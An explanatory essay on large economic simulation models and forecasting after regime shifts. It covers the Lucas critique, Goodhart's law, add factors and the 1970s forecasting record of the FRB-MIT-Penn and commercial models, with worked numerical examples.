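# Large simulation models and forecasting after a regime shift

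## Large simulation models and what a regime shift means

A large simulation model is a set of many equations that a computer solves step by step to trace how an economy, an epidemic or some other system changes over time. Central banks, governments and companies use such models to forecast and to compare policies. Modellers take the form of the equations partly from theory and estimate the numbers in them from past data. The forecasts therefore depend on the future resembling the past in the ways that matter. Economists have modelled whole national economies since the 1930s, so they have long experience of what happens when it does not, and most of the terms used to discuss the problem come from economics.

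*A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (Christ 1951) defines its terms much as economists still use them. A variable is endogenous if the model explains it and exogenous if the model takes it as given. Christ's stricter condition is that an exogenous variable must be statistically independent of the random disturbances in the equations. A parameter is a number in an equation that stays fixed while the variables change. A structure is a set of equations in which every parameter has a value, together with the probabilities of the disturbances. A model is the family of structures that obey the same restrictions, though most people also call a single structure a model.

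### A model of two equations

Suppose that households' consumption C depends on their income Y this year and last year, and that income is the sum of consumption and investment I:

C_t = a + b·Y_t + c·Y_{t−1} + u_t

Y_t = C_t + I_t

The subscript t marks the year. The disturbance u_t averages zero and stands for everything else that affects consumption. The second equation is an identity, true by definition, so it has no parameters to estimate. Investment is exogenous.

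An economist first collects, say, twenty years of figures and looks for the values of a, b and c that bring the consumption equation closest to them. The obvious method, ordinary least squares, gives a biased answer here. A year of unexplained high spending also raises income, through the second equation, so the fit credits income with some of what the disturbance did. Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, proved this in the 1940s, and econometricians then developed estimators that allow for it. Say that the estimates come out as a = 10, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for income gives

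Y_t = 20 + 2·I_t + 0.5·Y_{t−1} + 2·u_t

The economist now chooses values for investment, the exogenous variable, and sets the disturbances to zero. With investment at 40, income that starts at 200 stays there. If investment rises to 50 and remains at that level, income is 220 in the first year, 230 in the second and 235 in the third, and it keeps rising towards 240. "Simulation" here means using each year's result as an input to the next year's calculation.

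The last step is to add random shocks. If u is −3 in the second year, income is 224 instead of 230 that year and 232 instead of 235 the next. Repeating the run many times with new draws produces a spread of paths. The middle of the spread is used as the forecast, and its width as a measure of uncertainty. The width reflects random shocks under the estimated equations, but not the possibility that a, b or c will change.

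### From fifteen equations to more than a hundred

Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, built the first comprehensive model of a national economy in 1936, for the Netherlands, and later applied the approach to the United States and Britain. Lawrence Klein continued this work in the United States. Christ lists the equations of one of Klein's early models, which has three identities and twelve relations whose parameters Klein estimated from yearly data for the two decades up to 1941. Investment in plant depends on something close to profits and on the existing stock of capital. Rents depend on income, last year's rents and last year's occupancy rate. Other equations cover inventories, housing, wages, bond yields and money. Fourteen variables are set outside the model, including government spending, excise taxes and the excess reserves of banks.

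Klein and Arthur Goldberger published a later model of the United States in 1955. Adelman (2007) recalls that it was the first macroeconomic model anyone tried to solve on an electronic computer. In *The Dynamic Properties of the Klein-Goldberger Model*, Adelman and Adelman (1959) extrapolated the exogenous variables smoothly and ran the equations forward one hundred years on an IBM 650. They found no business cycle until they added random shocks of a reasonable size. *Business Cycle Analysis of Econometric Model Simulations*, by Zarnowitz, Boschan and colleagues, describes one set of runs in which they applied the shocks to the exogenous variables. Experiments like these soon became the normal way to study a model because the newer models were too large and too nonlinear for direct mathematical analysis, as Bert Hickman's 1972 volume *Econometric Models of Cyclical Behavior* explains.

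Staff of the US central bank built the Federal Reserve-MIT-Penn model, mainly between 1966 and 1970, with academics under Franco Modigliani at MIT and Albert Ando at the University of Pennsylvania. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) reports that the model started with 65 to 70 behavioural equations and had 124, along with 197 exogenous variables, by 1985. Graduate students wrote whole blocks of it (housing, wages, plant and equipment) in relative isolation, using data they had gathered themselves. Blocks that fitted well separately could give absurd results together. To test the combined model, the staff fed each quarter's computed values into the next for up to 38 quarters and checked whether the numbers stayed credible or exploded. They often exploded, and a run of 32 quarters that stayed reasonably close to the observed data counted as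 a major achievement.

Forecasters also corrected the equations by judgement before publishing a forecast. If actual consumption in the two-equation model had been 3 above the equation's prediction for several years, a forecaster would add 3 to the constant a, raising the forecast of this year's income by 6. Forecasters called these corrections intercept adjustments, add factors or, less politely, fudging. Backhouse and Cherrier report an observation by the economist Ray Fair about two models of the period, from the Wharton School and the US Commerce Department. The forecasts that the modellers issued in advance, with add factors and guessed exogenous variables, were more accurate than those the equations alone gave with the actual exogenous values. Commercial clients were content to pay for the modellers' judgement, but because that judgement affected the forecasts, a good published record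 is weak evidence for the equations.

### Structural and reduced-form relations

The equations for consumption and income in the small example form a structural model because the economist means them to describe how households decide and how the accounts add up. The solved equation for income is a reduced-form relation, which links observed variables without describing the mechanism behind them. An analyst who had never thought about households could have regressed income on investment and last year's income, found the coefficients 20, 2 and 0.5, and forecast just as well. Christ grants that a forecaster needs only the reduced form while the structure stays the same, and that its parameters are easier to estimate.

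A structural model and a reduced form fitted to past data can give different answers when the structure changes. In a small teaching model from UMBC's *ECON 423*, households spend 70 cents of each extra dollar of after-tax income, and the government takes 20 cents of each extra dollar of income in tax. An extra dollar of government spending then raises income in the same period by 1/(1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or $2.27. If the government raises the tax rate to 30 per cent, the figure falls to 1/(1 − 0.7 × 0.7), or $1.96. A reduced form fitted to the years of the lower rate still gives $2.27. An analyst with the structural model can change the tax rate and get the right answer, provided that households still spend 70 cents. Economists call a parameter invariant, or autonomous in older texts, if it keeps its value when a specified part of the system changes. In his 1976 critique, Robert Lucas challenged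 the assumption that behaviour such as household spending is invariant, arguing that people revise their decision rules when policy changes.

An unconditional forecast is a claim about what will happen, so the forecaster has to predict the exogenous variables too. A conditional forecast is a claim about what happens if stated inputs or policies hold, such as "income will be 220 if investment is 50". The estimated effect of a policy is the difference between two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without it. *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) quotes a 1941 funding note in which the economist Jakob Marschak called the prediction of events nobody controls "meteorological" and the estimation of a policy's effects "engineering". He warned that the regression coefficients for the two purposes are often quite different. A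 model can therefore have a good record of forecasting the economy and still give a government a wrong estimate of what a tax cut will do.

### Five changes that look alike

A regime is a period in which the rules, behaviour and long-run levels that generate the data stay the same. A regime shift is a change in any of these. Christ had an easy case. He left 1942 to 1945 out of his sample because direct government controls had displaced some of the ordinary economic relationships. Most cases are harder because very different events can produce the same change in the data, such as a town's evening electricity use suddenly running a fifth above the forecast.

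- There may have been a large shock within the regime, such as a cold spell of a severity the town sees once in twenty years. Households respond to cold as they always have, and use drops back when the weather turns.
- The policy rule, meaning the systematic way in which a policymaker responds to conditions, may have changed. The utility used to raise the evening price whenever supplies ran short, and it has stopped doing so.
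- Behaviour may have changed. With the same tariff and the same weather, people have begun to charge electric cars when they get home.
- There may have been a location shift, a change in the long-run average. A new hospital draws the same amount every evening, while households respond to cold and to price as before.
- The measuring instrument may have changed. The utility has replaced old meters that ran slow, and nobody is using more electricity than last year.

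The forecaster should leave the model alone after the cold spell, raise its constant after the hospital opens, and correct the old records after the meters change. One evening's reading isn't enough to identify the cause. A few weeks of readings will usually show whether it was a cold spell, and the new tariff rule and the new meters will be recorded in the utility's own files. Telling changed behaviour from a location shift takes longer. The hospital adds the same amount to every evening's error, while the cars may add more on working days than at weekends. The categories also overlap. A flat evening price may lead people to plug in at six o'clock, and if they keep doing it, the average moves too.

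The people who ran these models worried about changes in measurement. In a memorandum on maintaining the Federal Reserve-MIT-Penn model, quoted by Backhouse and Cherrier, Ando gave three reasons why equations drift as new data arrive: institutions change, the theory is mistaken, or statisticians subtly change how they define the variables. Christ ran into a suspected measurement problem. His series for private capital fell from $110.1 billion in 1941 to $98.8 billion in 1946, in 1934 prices, while output rose enormously, and his production equations implied that extra capital reduced output. Wartime tax law had let firms write off war plants in five years or less, so the series probably understated the true stock. But when Christ tried figures that were revised upward, the estimated effect of capital became even more negative.

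### Why more equations and a better fit do not protect a model

Klein's consumption equation shows that a model can fit one period closely and still forecast the next badly. It put consumption about 15 and 16 per cent too low for 1946 and 1947, and these errors were five to six times the largest in the years Klein had used for estimation. Christ suspected that the cause was the public's real cash balances, which were about twice their interwar peak after the war. Between the wars those balances had followed a smooth trend, so no analysis of interwar data could have detected any effect they had on spending. Christ added them to the equation, but it still failed its test for 1948, because consumption stayed high while the balances shrank. Three years of data were too few to show whether the war had caused a long shock, changed people's habits or moved the average level of spending.

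A model can also fit well even when the data can't separate the effects of its variables. Suppose that income in the two-equation example had barely changed from one year to the next throughout the sample. The data would then fix the sum of b and c at 0.75 but barely constrain their individual values. Weights of 0.5 on current income and 0.25 on last year's would fit almost exactly as well as 0.25 and 0.5. Yet a rise in investment from 40 to 50 would raise first-year income by 20 with the first pair of weights and by 13 with the second. Christ makes the general point that several structures can generate the same distribution of observations and still differ in what they imply about policy.

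In March 1968 Frank de Leeuw, one of the central bank's modellers, found that he could reduce simulation errors by giving current income less weight in the consumption equation and past income more. He made the change to improve the fit, but it also altered the policy advice drawn from the model. He noted that the effects of policy would now build up more gradually, and that extra government spending would have a larger effect than a tax cut of the same size. Modigliani objected on theoretical grounds when he found current income missing altogether from some of the equations.

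Repeated adjustment of this sort makes standard errors misleading. Christ warned that economists who choose a model's form after looking at the data will get standard errors that are too small, and so will have too much confidence in their estimates. Robert Gordon complained in 1972 that the even larger Brookings model had become almost devoid of theory, because the economists maintaining it had altered equations and added dummy variables (terms that switch on for chosen periods) wherever these helped it track past output.

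Extra equations add detail and sometimes an important mechanism. They also add parameters that must still hold after a regime shift and exogenous variables that someone has to guess. Because the equations are simultaneous, an error in one spreads to others. In the small example, an error of 3 in consumption becomes an error of 6 in income within the year.

Christ tested his own revised model on data for 1948. Nine of its ten estimated equations fitted that year about as well as their fit in the sample period suggested they would. He then compared the model's forecasts with a rule that next year's value will equal this year's, and the rule came closer for 7 of 13 variables. One year is thin evidence, and Christ fairly replied that such a rule is useless for predicting the effects of a new policy, whereas a structural model might be useful. His reply holds only if the model's parameters stay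 the same under the new policy, and a close fit to data from before the policy is no evidence that they will.

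## The Lucas critique: the argument and its premises

The American economist Robert Lucas expected the parameters to change with policy because how much people spend, invest and charge depends partly on what they expect the government to do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he concluded that simulations with the large models of the day were, in principle, useless for judging alternative policies. More data from the old policy would not meet his objection, because even perfect estimates of the parameters under that policy would differ from the true parameters under a new one.

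### A trade-off that disappears in use

Take an economy in which unemployment U follows

U = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected, say because each firm mistakes part of a general rise in prices for stronger demand for its own product and hires more staff.

For years the central bank has kept inflation near 2 per cent, and people expect 2. In some years inflation comes out at 1 per cent and unemployment at 5.5; in others the figures are 3 and 4.5. An economist who plots them finds a perfectly straight line:

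U = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The economist concludes from the line that inflation of 6 per cent would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. The government likes this trade-off and tells the central bank to raise inflation to 6 per cent. But once people expect that rate, it no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. The line is now U = 8 − 0.5 × inflation.

How the economy gets there depends on how people learn. If they immediately believe an announcement of the new policy, unemployment never falls. They might instead adjust their expectations each year by half the gap between the inflation they expected and the inflation they got.

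| Year of 6% inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Forecast from the old line | Old line plus last year's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 4.88 | 3 | 4.75 |

The old line is exactly right in the first year, which will probably strengthen everyone's confidence in it. Over the whole transition, the country gains the equivalent of four years with unemployment one point lower, and inflation is permanently four points higher.

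The last column applies an add factor of the kind forecasters used in the 1960s. By the fifth year its error is about 0.1 points, while the unadjusted line is off by nearly 2. But the adjustment doesn't change the slope, so an economist using the adjusted equation, 8 − 0.5 × inflation, will wrongly report that 10 per cent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, shows what happens when this mistake is repeated, using an example of the same form from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Each time policymakers follow the advice, inflation rises, and re-estimating the equation then raises its constant. The process can stop when the estimated trade-off no longer makes further inflation look worthwhile, at which point unemployment is where it began.

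### Lucas's equations

Lucas wrote the standard approach as a single equation:

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of variables the modeller takes as given (including policy), θ is the list of parameters, and ε is the random shocks. Comparing policies by inserting different future paths for x makes sense only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

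Lucas's objection starts from x. In the standard approach the path of x is arbitrary, meaning that no probabilities describe it. But a firm can't decide whether to build a factory if future prices and taxes may do anything at all. It must have some view of how they will behave, and that view is already inside θ. Lucas therefore proposed two equations:

x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

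The first is the policy rule, with parameters λ and an unpredictable part η. A change of policy is a change in λ, which alters the path of x, as in the standard approach, and also alters θ. In the worked economy, λ is the average rate of inflation that the central bank aims for, and θ consists of the constant and the slope of the line. The constant is 5 + 0.5λ, so it is 6 when λ is 2 and 8 when λ is 6. An economist can forecast the effect of the new policy by using this function, but not by knowing only that the constant has always been 6.

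### Autonomy before Lucas, and Goodhart's law

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch set out the idea of autonomy in a memorandum for a 1938 conference on Tinbergen's work for the League of Nations. *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (Hendry and Morgan, 2012) includes both the memorandum and Tinbergen's reply.

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and explained it with a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road will give an accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. A driver can use this relation, but it doesn't describe how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have far more autonomy because they describe parts of the mechanism whatever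 happens to the other parts. Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it comes from combining several others, and he noted that it can never be more autonomous than the relations behind it. The line U = 6 − 0.5 × inflation is confluent because it combines the way firms respond to surprises with the fact that people expected 2 per cent inflation.

Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from observed constancy, since a relation may hold for decades only because nothing has happened that would break it. He treated autonomy as a matter of degree. He saw the search for autonomous relations as an art that requires knowledge of the facts, because statistics alone can't tell an original relation from a derived one. Lucas suspected that the equations for household and business behaviour, which modellers had treated as autonomous, were themselves derived partly from the policy rule.

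Marschak, whom Lucas credits in a footnote, argued in his 1953 essay *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* that the knowledge a decision-maker needs depends on the decision. A monopolist choosing its output under an unchanged sales tax can use the past relation between output and profit. If the tax is going to change, the firm needs to know how the tax affects that relation.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related point in 1975 while discussing British monetary statistics. He observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when the authorities try to use them for control. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and the economy in the worked example is an instance of it. The law also covers breakdowns that need no change in expectations, as when banks move business out of whichever deposits the central bank is controlling. Lucas's argument concerns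 one mechanism, a change in expectations. Economists can sometimes use that mechanism to calculate the new coefficients, and the argument applies even where nobody is targeting a statistic.

### Three examples

**Consumption.** Lucas started from Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, roughly the steady income that they expect over the long run. John Muth had worked out when it is rational to estimate permanent income from a weighted average of past incomes. It is if actual income consists of a part that drifts, with lasting changes, and a part that fluctuates from year to year. The fitted equation is then

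c_t = k(1−β)·y_t + kβ(1−m)·(y_t + m·y_{t−1} + m²·y_{t−2} + …) + u_t

where k is the share people spend, β discounts the future and m measures how much weight they give to older incomes. Now the government announces a permanent tax cut of $100 a year. People who understand it raise their spending by 100k at once. The fitted equation, as Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, shows, gives only 100k(1−βm) in the first year. With k at 0.9, β at 0.95 and m at 0.6, people spend an extra $90, and the equation predicts $39, then $59, then $72.

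The error fades in this case, but it can persist in others. If the payment grows by 2 per cent a year and people know that it will, the equation's prediction settles at about 60 per cent of the true effect. Random payments change the weights themselves. If they made year-to-year fluctuations in income four times as variable, people would reduce the weight on the latest year's income from 0.4 to about 0.23, because one good year would be a less reliable guide to future income.

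The same theory predicts that people spend less of a temporary payment than of ordinary income. Taylor regressed US consumption from January 2000 to October 2008 on its own past value, disposable income and, as a separate variable, the tax rebates of 2008. An extra dollar of ordinary income was associated with about 21 cents more spending in the same month, and an extra dollar of rebate with about 5 cents. The direction fits the theory, but this is one episode and the rebate estimate is imprecise.

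In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how US tax changes affected firms' purchases of equipment. Their method treated every change as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to see an investment tax credit as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

Suppose a firm whose capital costs 14 per cent a year buys a $100 machine that loses 15 per cent of its value a year. Lucas used these rates. Without a credit, a year's use costs the firm $114 less the $85 the machine is still worth, or $29. A permanent credit of 7 per cent cuts the price to $93, but it also cuts the resale value, because next year's buyers can get new machines at the same discount. The cost therefore falls only to $27. If the credit will be gone next year, the used machine will be worth the full $85, and the cost falls to $21. Firms that think a credit may arrive next year also have a reason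 to wait, so investment is lower before the credit and jumps more when it arrives.

Lucas calculated how much firms' desired capital rises when the credit takes effect. The rise is about 4.5 times what the Hall-Jorgenson method implies if the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, and about 7 times if it comes and goes almost every year. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and thought that more realistic delays would reduce the 4.5 somewhat. He also assumed that firms know the odds of the credit starting or ending. For the actual credit of 1962, he conceded that it would be difficult or perhaps impossible to infer what rule firms believed the credit followed, because the policy was new.

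**The Phillips curve.** This is the name for the historical relation between inflation and unemployment, and Lucas built a small model of why surprises matter. Suppliers sell in many separate markets. Each sees the price in its own market but can't tell how much of a rise is local, which is a reason to produce more, and how much is general, which is not. Suppliers judge by experience. If local price movements have variance τ² and surprises in the general price level have variance σ², they attribute a fraction w = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise to their own market. If β now stands for their response to a change in relative price, total output is

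output = normal output + wβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

This has the same form as the economy in the worked example, except that policy now affects the slope too. When the variances are equal, w is a half. If erratic policy then triples σ², w falls to a quarter, and a point of surprise inflation raises output by half as much as before.

Economists of the time often included past inflation in such equations and added up the coefficients to get a "long-run" trade-off. Lucas showed that this fails as well. Suppose that inflation in the example economy used to move halfway back to 2 per cent each year, and people knew it. They therefore expected inflation to be 1 per cent plus half of last year's rate, so the data give U = 5.5 − 0.5 × this year's inflation + 0.25 × last year's. With inflation held at 6 per cent, the equation gives unemployment of 4 per cent, but the correct figure is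 still 5 per cent. The coefficient on last year's inflation reflects how persistent inflation was under the old policy, and the new policy makes it more persistent.

### Why good forecasts are weak evidence

Lucas praised the large models' forecasting record but denied that it supported their use for policy. He reasoned that if θ were fixed, short-run accuracy would imply reliable long-run simulations. Forecasters did not act as if they believed θ was fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, although more data should make estimates of a fixed θ more precise. They also re-estimated equations often and relied on add factors.

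Such habits make sense if the parameters drift. Thomas Cooley and Prescott had proposed a model in which θ takes a random step each period. Under that model, a forecaster who relies on recent data can do well for a few quarters, but uncertainty about the long run grows without limit. If the constant in an equation moves by about 0.1 a quarter, it will typically have moved by about 1 after a hundred quarters. Lucas then argued that part of the drift isn't random, because it comes from people adapting to changes in policies and prices. A government that adopts a new policy pushes θ in a particular direction, which a model of random drift can't predict.

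Some practitioners hoped that θ would change slowly enough for simulations to stay accurate for a few quarters. Lucas answered that some policies change it abruptly. If the government imposes an income tax surcharge that it says is temporary, people keep their spending up while their after-tax income falls, so the share of that income they spend rises immediately.

Lucas therefore concluded that economists could compare only policy rules that people understand. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued that nobody can use data to test the claims made for discretion, but he did not claim to have proved that fixed rules work better.

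### The premises and the objections to them

As an argument against a particular simulation, the critique needs four premises:

1. The model's coefficients reflect people's decision rules.
2. Those decision rules depend on the policy that people expect.
3. People notice the change of policy and believe that it will last.
4. The resulting change in the coefficients is large enough to matter for the question asked.

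Lucas's own summary uses little more than the first two premises. He concludes that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of the model. Even if that is true, a given forecast may still be accurate enough to use, so most of the later dispute is about whether people believe the policy has changed and how large the effect is.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, uses American football to explain the connection between coefficients and decisions. A team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards, and in its own half it nearly always kicks the ball away on the fourth. Anyone can forecast this from past games without understanding football. But if the league allowed six attempts, anyone who understood football would stop expecting a kick on the fourth.

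Some of the models' equations are not decision rules, though. Accounting identities hold under any policy, and how much a factory can produce depends on its machines. Lucas thought that random drift probably described changes in technology well. The critique therefore applies to fewer equations, but it still affects most of the models' policy advice, which relied on the equations for consumption, investment and wages, and a simulation that uses those equations depends on all of them at once.

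**Expected policy.** A household with no savings and no access to credit may spend a tax cut whether it is temporary or permanent. The coefficient that measures how total spending responds to a tax cut then combines households like this with households that consider future policy, and only part of it changes when policy changes. The theory doesn't determine how large that part is, so it has to be estimated from data.

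Sims raised a different objection. He accepted that expectations matter but denied that economists must model them. He compared the problem to a tax on peanuts, whose effect depends on both supply and demand. If the tax has often varied for reasons unrelated to supply or demand, an economist can measure its effect on prices directly, without estimating either. In the same way, past data on interest rates already include whatever effect each change had on people's expectations.

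The method requires an economist to separate what policymakers did from how the public responded. Sims doubted that existing models, including those with rational expectations, did this reliably. The method also requires past actions that resemble the proposed one, both in size and in pattern over time. If policy used to move up and down at random in steps of 3 per cent, twelve rises of 3 per cent in a row are as far outside experience as a single rise of 25 per cent. Sims regarded the Lucas critique as a special case of this familiar warning against extrapolation, and as a "cautionary footnote" to policy analysis.

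He argued that economists who kept re-examining the Phillips curve data during a deliberate inflation would soon find that unemployment depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. In the example economy, they would find this within a few years. But the data would exist only because the government had already tried the policy, so they would come too late for an economist who had to advise on it beforehand.

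Lucas's examples compare one permanent policy with another. Sims replied that permanent changes of regime are rare by definition: "If they occurred often they would not be permanent." Most policy comes from a contest between groups whose strength rises and falls. Suppose one party wants the money supply to grow fast, another wants it to grow slowly, and actual policy lies somewhere between, depending on who is stronger. People who have lived with this for decades expect the swings and already allow for them, so a further swing gives them no reason to change their behaviour. Sims would call the contest one continuing policy rule. He added that governments have often broken their announced plans, so the public has good reason to doubt the next announcement.

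Lucas had considered people who do not understand the new policy. They may take it for noise at first and learn slowly, and he saw no reason to think the old equation would forecast their behaviour correctly in the meantime. Sims conceded that if one party has held power for so long that all the data come from its rule, an explicit model of expectations may better predict what will happen under the other. The economy in the worked example is a case like this, because nobody in it has seen 6 per cent inflation.

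Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, measured how large the effect Lucas warned about might be in a model economy with two regimes of money growth. People in the model know both regimes but not which one is in force, so they use Bayesian updating to revise the probability of each as new data arrive. Leeper and Zha divide the effect of a policy action into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people keep believing that the present regime is in force. The expectations-formation effect, which is the one Lucas warned about, is whatever their change of belief adds.

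The first experiments use two very different regimes, with money growing by about 3 per cent a year in one and 13 per cent in the other. The central bank starts in the low-growth regime and adds a small stimulus every month for four years, each two-thirds the size of an ordinary monthly surprise. The probability that people assign to the low-growth regime falls from 98 per cent to 4 per cent. By the end, their change of belief has lowered output by nearly 4 per cent, which cancels the direct gain from the stimulus. In a second experiment, the central bank delivers the same total stimulus in four enormous monthly doses. People quickly conclude that the regime has changed, then return to their earlier belief just as quickly. After four years, the expectations-formation effect on output is about a twentieth of what it was under the slow stimulus. Small, persistent changes therefore cause larger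 errors in a fixed model than large, brief ones do, at least over four years.

Leeper and Zha then chose regimes closer to US experience, with average money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent. The slow stimulus raised output by 4 per cent and prices by 19 per cent, and people's beliefs hardly moved. In this case the critique was correct in principle but made almost no difference to the forecast.

Leeper and Zha also offer a test that an adviser can run before acting, which is to divide the predicted direct effect by its usual size. If the ratio is near 2 or higher, people may well conclude that the regime has changed, and the forecast is suspect. They call interventions well below that level modest, and find that many of the options the US Federal Reserve routinely considers qualify. The test can give a false alarm, as it did in the experiment with US-style regimes, where the ratio for output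 was above 3. It can also miss a real danger when people already doubt the present regime. People in the model know in advance which policies are possible and how long each tends to last, so the results are a poor guide to a policy that nobody has imagined.

Many economists drew a stronger conclusion than these premises support. Sims, in *Monetary Policy Models*, recalls that many, perhaps most, took the critique to mean that economists could offer nothing useful on month-to-month monetary policy choices. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, blame Lucas for the overstatement. They read him as claiming that nobody can identify how policy affects the economy when policy also responds to it, and they argue that such claims delayed useful work on stabilisation policy for at least a decade. The charge fits his opening pages better than his conclusion,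 where he called forecasting with θ(λ) demanding but "entirely operational". Taylor reads the paper as constructive because each of its examples includes a way to calculate the correct answer.

### If expectations are not rational

Lucas's examples assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts use the model's own probabilities and all the information available to them. As Sims noted, this assumption is stronger than the critique requires, though critics often treat it as the weak point of the whole argument. The old coefficients fail whenever expectations respond systematically to policy, even if they respond incorrectly. In the table above, people learn by a crude rule and are wrong every year, and the line U = 6 − 0.5 × inflation still stops holding.

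Without rational expectations, an economist cannot calculate the new coefficients from the policy alone. If everyone understands and believes the new policy, the constant rises immediately from 6 to 8. If half the population learns in time and the other half goes on expecting 2 per cent inflation for ever, average expected inflation settles at 4 per cent, the constant at 7 and unemployment at 4 per cent. Unemployment is then permanently lower, but by only half as much as the old line predicted. If nobody's expectations change, the constant stays at 6 and the critique does not apply. Determining which case holds requires evidence about how people form expectations, and data from a period of steady 2 per cent inflation contain almost none.

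One response is to estimate the learning rule and treat it as the fixed part of the model, but the rule may change too. If people always close half the gap each year, the government can hold unemployment at 4 per cent indefinitely by raising inflation to 4 per cent and then adding one point every year, so that people's forecasts are always 2 points too low. After several years of the same mistake, people would probably begin to extrapolate the rise. The learning rule would then change because the policy had changed, and the model would fail for the reason Lucas gave.

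## The macroeconomic models of the 1970s and the causes of their failure

In the 1970s, economic conditions in the United States were unlike any in the data used to build the large American models. Inflation, which had been between 1 and 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s, reached 12 per cent in December 1974 and more than 14 per cent in March 1980. Unemployment rose to 9 per cent in 1975. Economists called the combination stagflation. In the models, as in John Maynard Keynes's theory, output and jobs depended on total spending. The models also included a Phillips curve, so in their simulations high inflation normally came with low unemployment.

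Lucas and Sargent argued in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, presented at a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference in June 1978, that these models were of no value for guiding policy and that no repair then under way would help. Models of the late 1960s had implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4 per cent if it accepted 4 per cent inflation. Monetary and fiscal policy in the 1970s was inflationary on average, so by that logic the decade's average unemployment should have been the lowest since the 1940s, but it was the highest since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale".

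The official figures support Lucas and Sargent on the outcome. Unemployment averaged a little over 6 per cent in the 1970s, against just under 5 per cent in the 1960s. The promised combination of inflation and unemployment had already failed to appear by 1971, two years before the first oil shock, when inflation was slightly above 4 per cent and unemployment close to 6. Their inference about the cause is weaker. A model's predictions depend on all its inputs, including the price of imported oil, which roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Lucas and Sargent did not report a simulation that included this increase. They also conceded that the models' advice could not be blamed for the erratic course of actual policy.

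### The forecasting record

Some economists doubted the models' forecasts before stagflation began. *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972) compared the Federal Reserve-MIT-Penn model with single equations that each predicted one variable, such as output, unemployment or an interest rate, using only its own past values and past forecast errors. These equations had no inputs for a tax rise or a change in monetary policy. The large model's one-quarter-ahead predictions were closer for most variables over the years used for estimation, but the small equations were closer for most variables in the quarters that followed. *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) made a wider comparison and found that the large models were not generally better than mechanical equations of this sort.

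One would expect Nelson's reversal if the large model fit the sample partly because the modellers had repeatedly adjusted it to do so. His data end too early for oil or double-digit inflation to explain the reversal.

Lucas and Sargent were too harsh about unemployment forecasts when they described the models' record as very poor on every dimension except very short-term unconditional forecasting. McNees, in *An Empirical Assessment of "New Theories" of Inflation and Unemployment*, tested the published forecasts against an equation of Sargent's. In 1973 Sargent had combined rational expectations with the idea of a natural rate of unemployment, the rate that prevails when inflation is what people expected (5 per cent in the worked economy above). If only surprises move unemployment away from this rate, then nothing known in advance should improve on a forecast from unemployment's own past.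 Sargent's equation therefore predicts unemployment from its values in the previous three quarters, and he challenged his opponents to beat it.

McNees compared it with the forecasts of three commercial services, Chase, DRI and Wharton, from the third quarter of 1970 to the second quarter of 1977. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the forecast change in the unemployment rate, in percentage points.

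| Forecast | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 6 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent's equation | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Chase | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| DRI | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Wharton | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An error of one point amounted to nearly a million people, so none of these forecasts was good. But the services did better than Sargent's equation at horizons of a year or more. It is unclear how much their models contributed to this, because the forecasters had adjusted the results by judgement. An early model of Ray Fair's, run without adjustments, had a typical error of 1.1 points at four quarters, compared with 1.3 for Sargent's equation, and McNees thought the gap too small for a firm conclusion. A later model of Fair's did much better, with an error of 0.8 compared with 1.7 at six quarters, but it had the advantage of using the actual values of its exogenous variables.

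McNees also added one variable to Sargent's equation, the gap between actual and potential output in the previous quarter. It improved the fit by far more than chance would explain, which contradicts the claim that no other past information helps. Sargent had found the same in 1973 when he added the money supply and government deficits, though he warned against reading much into tests within the sample. McNees concluded that the case for Sargent's model was unproven.

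The record for inflation was worse. The economist Robert Gordon had estimated a wage and price model on data up to the middle of 1971. McNees reports that its typical error afterwards was 2.4 percentage points at an annual rate, nearly two and a half times its error within the sample. The equation failed this test even though Gordon had altered it in 1975, after several of the difficult years. McNees (1992), in *How large are economic forecast errors?*, examined a longer record and found that by far the largest errors were sustained underestimates of rising inflation in 1973–75 and 1978–80.

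### Sims and the restrictions behind the equations

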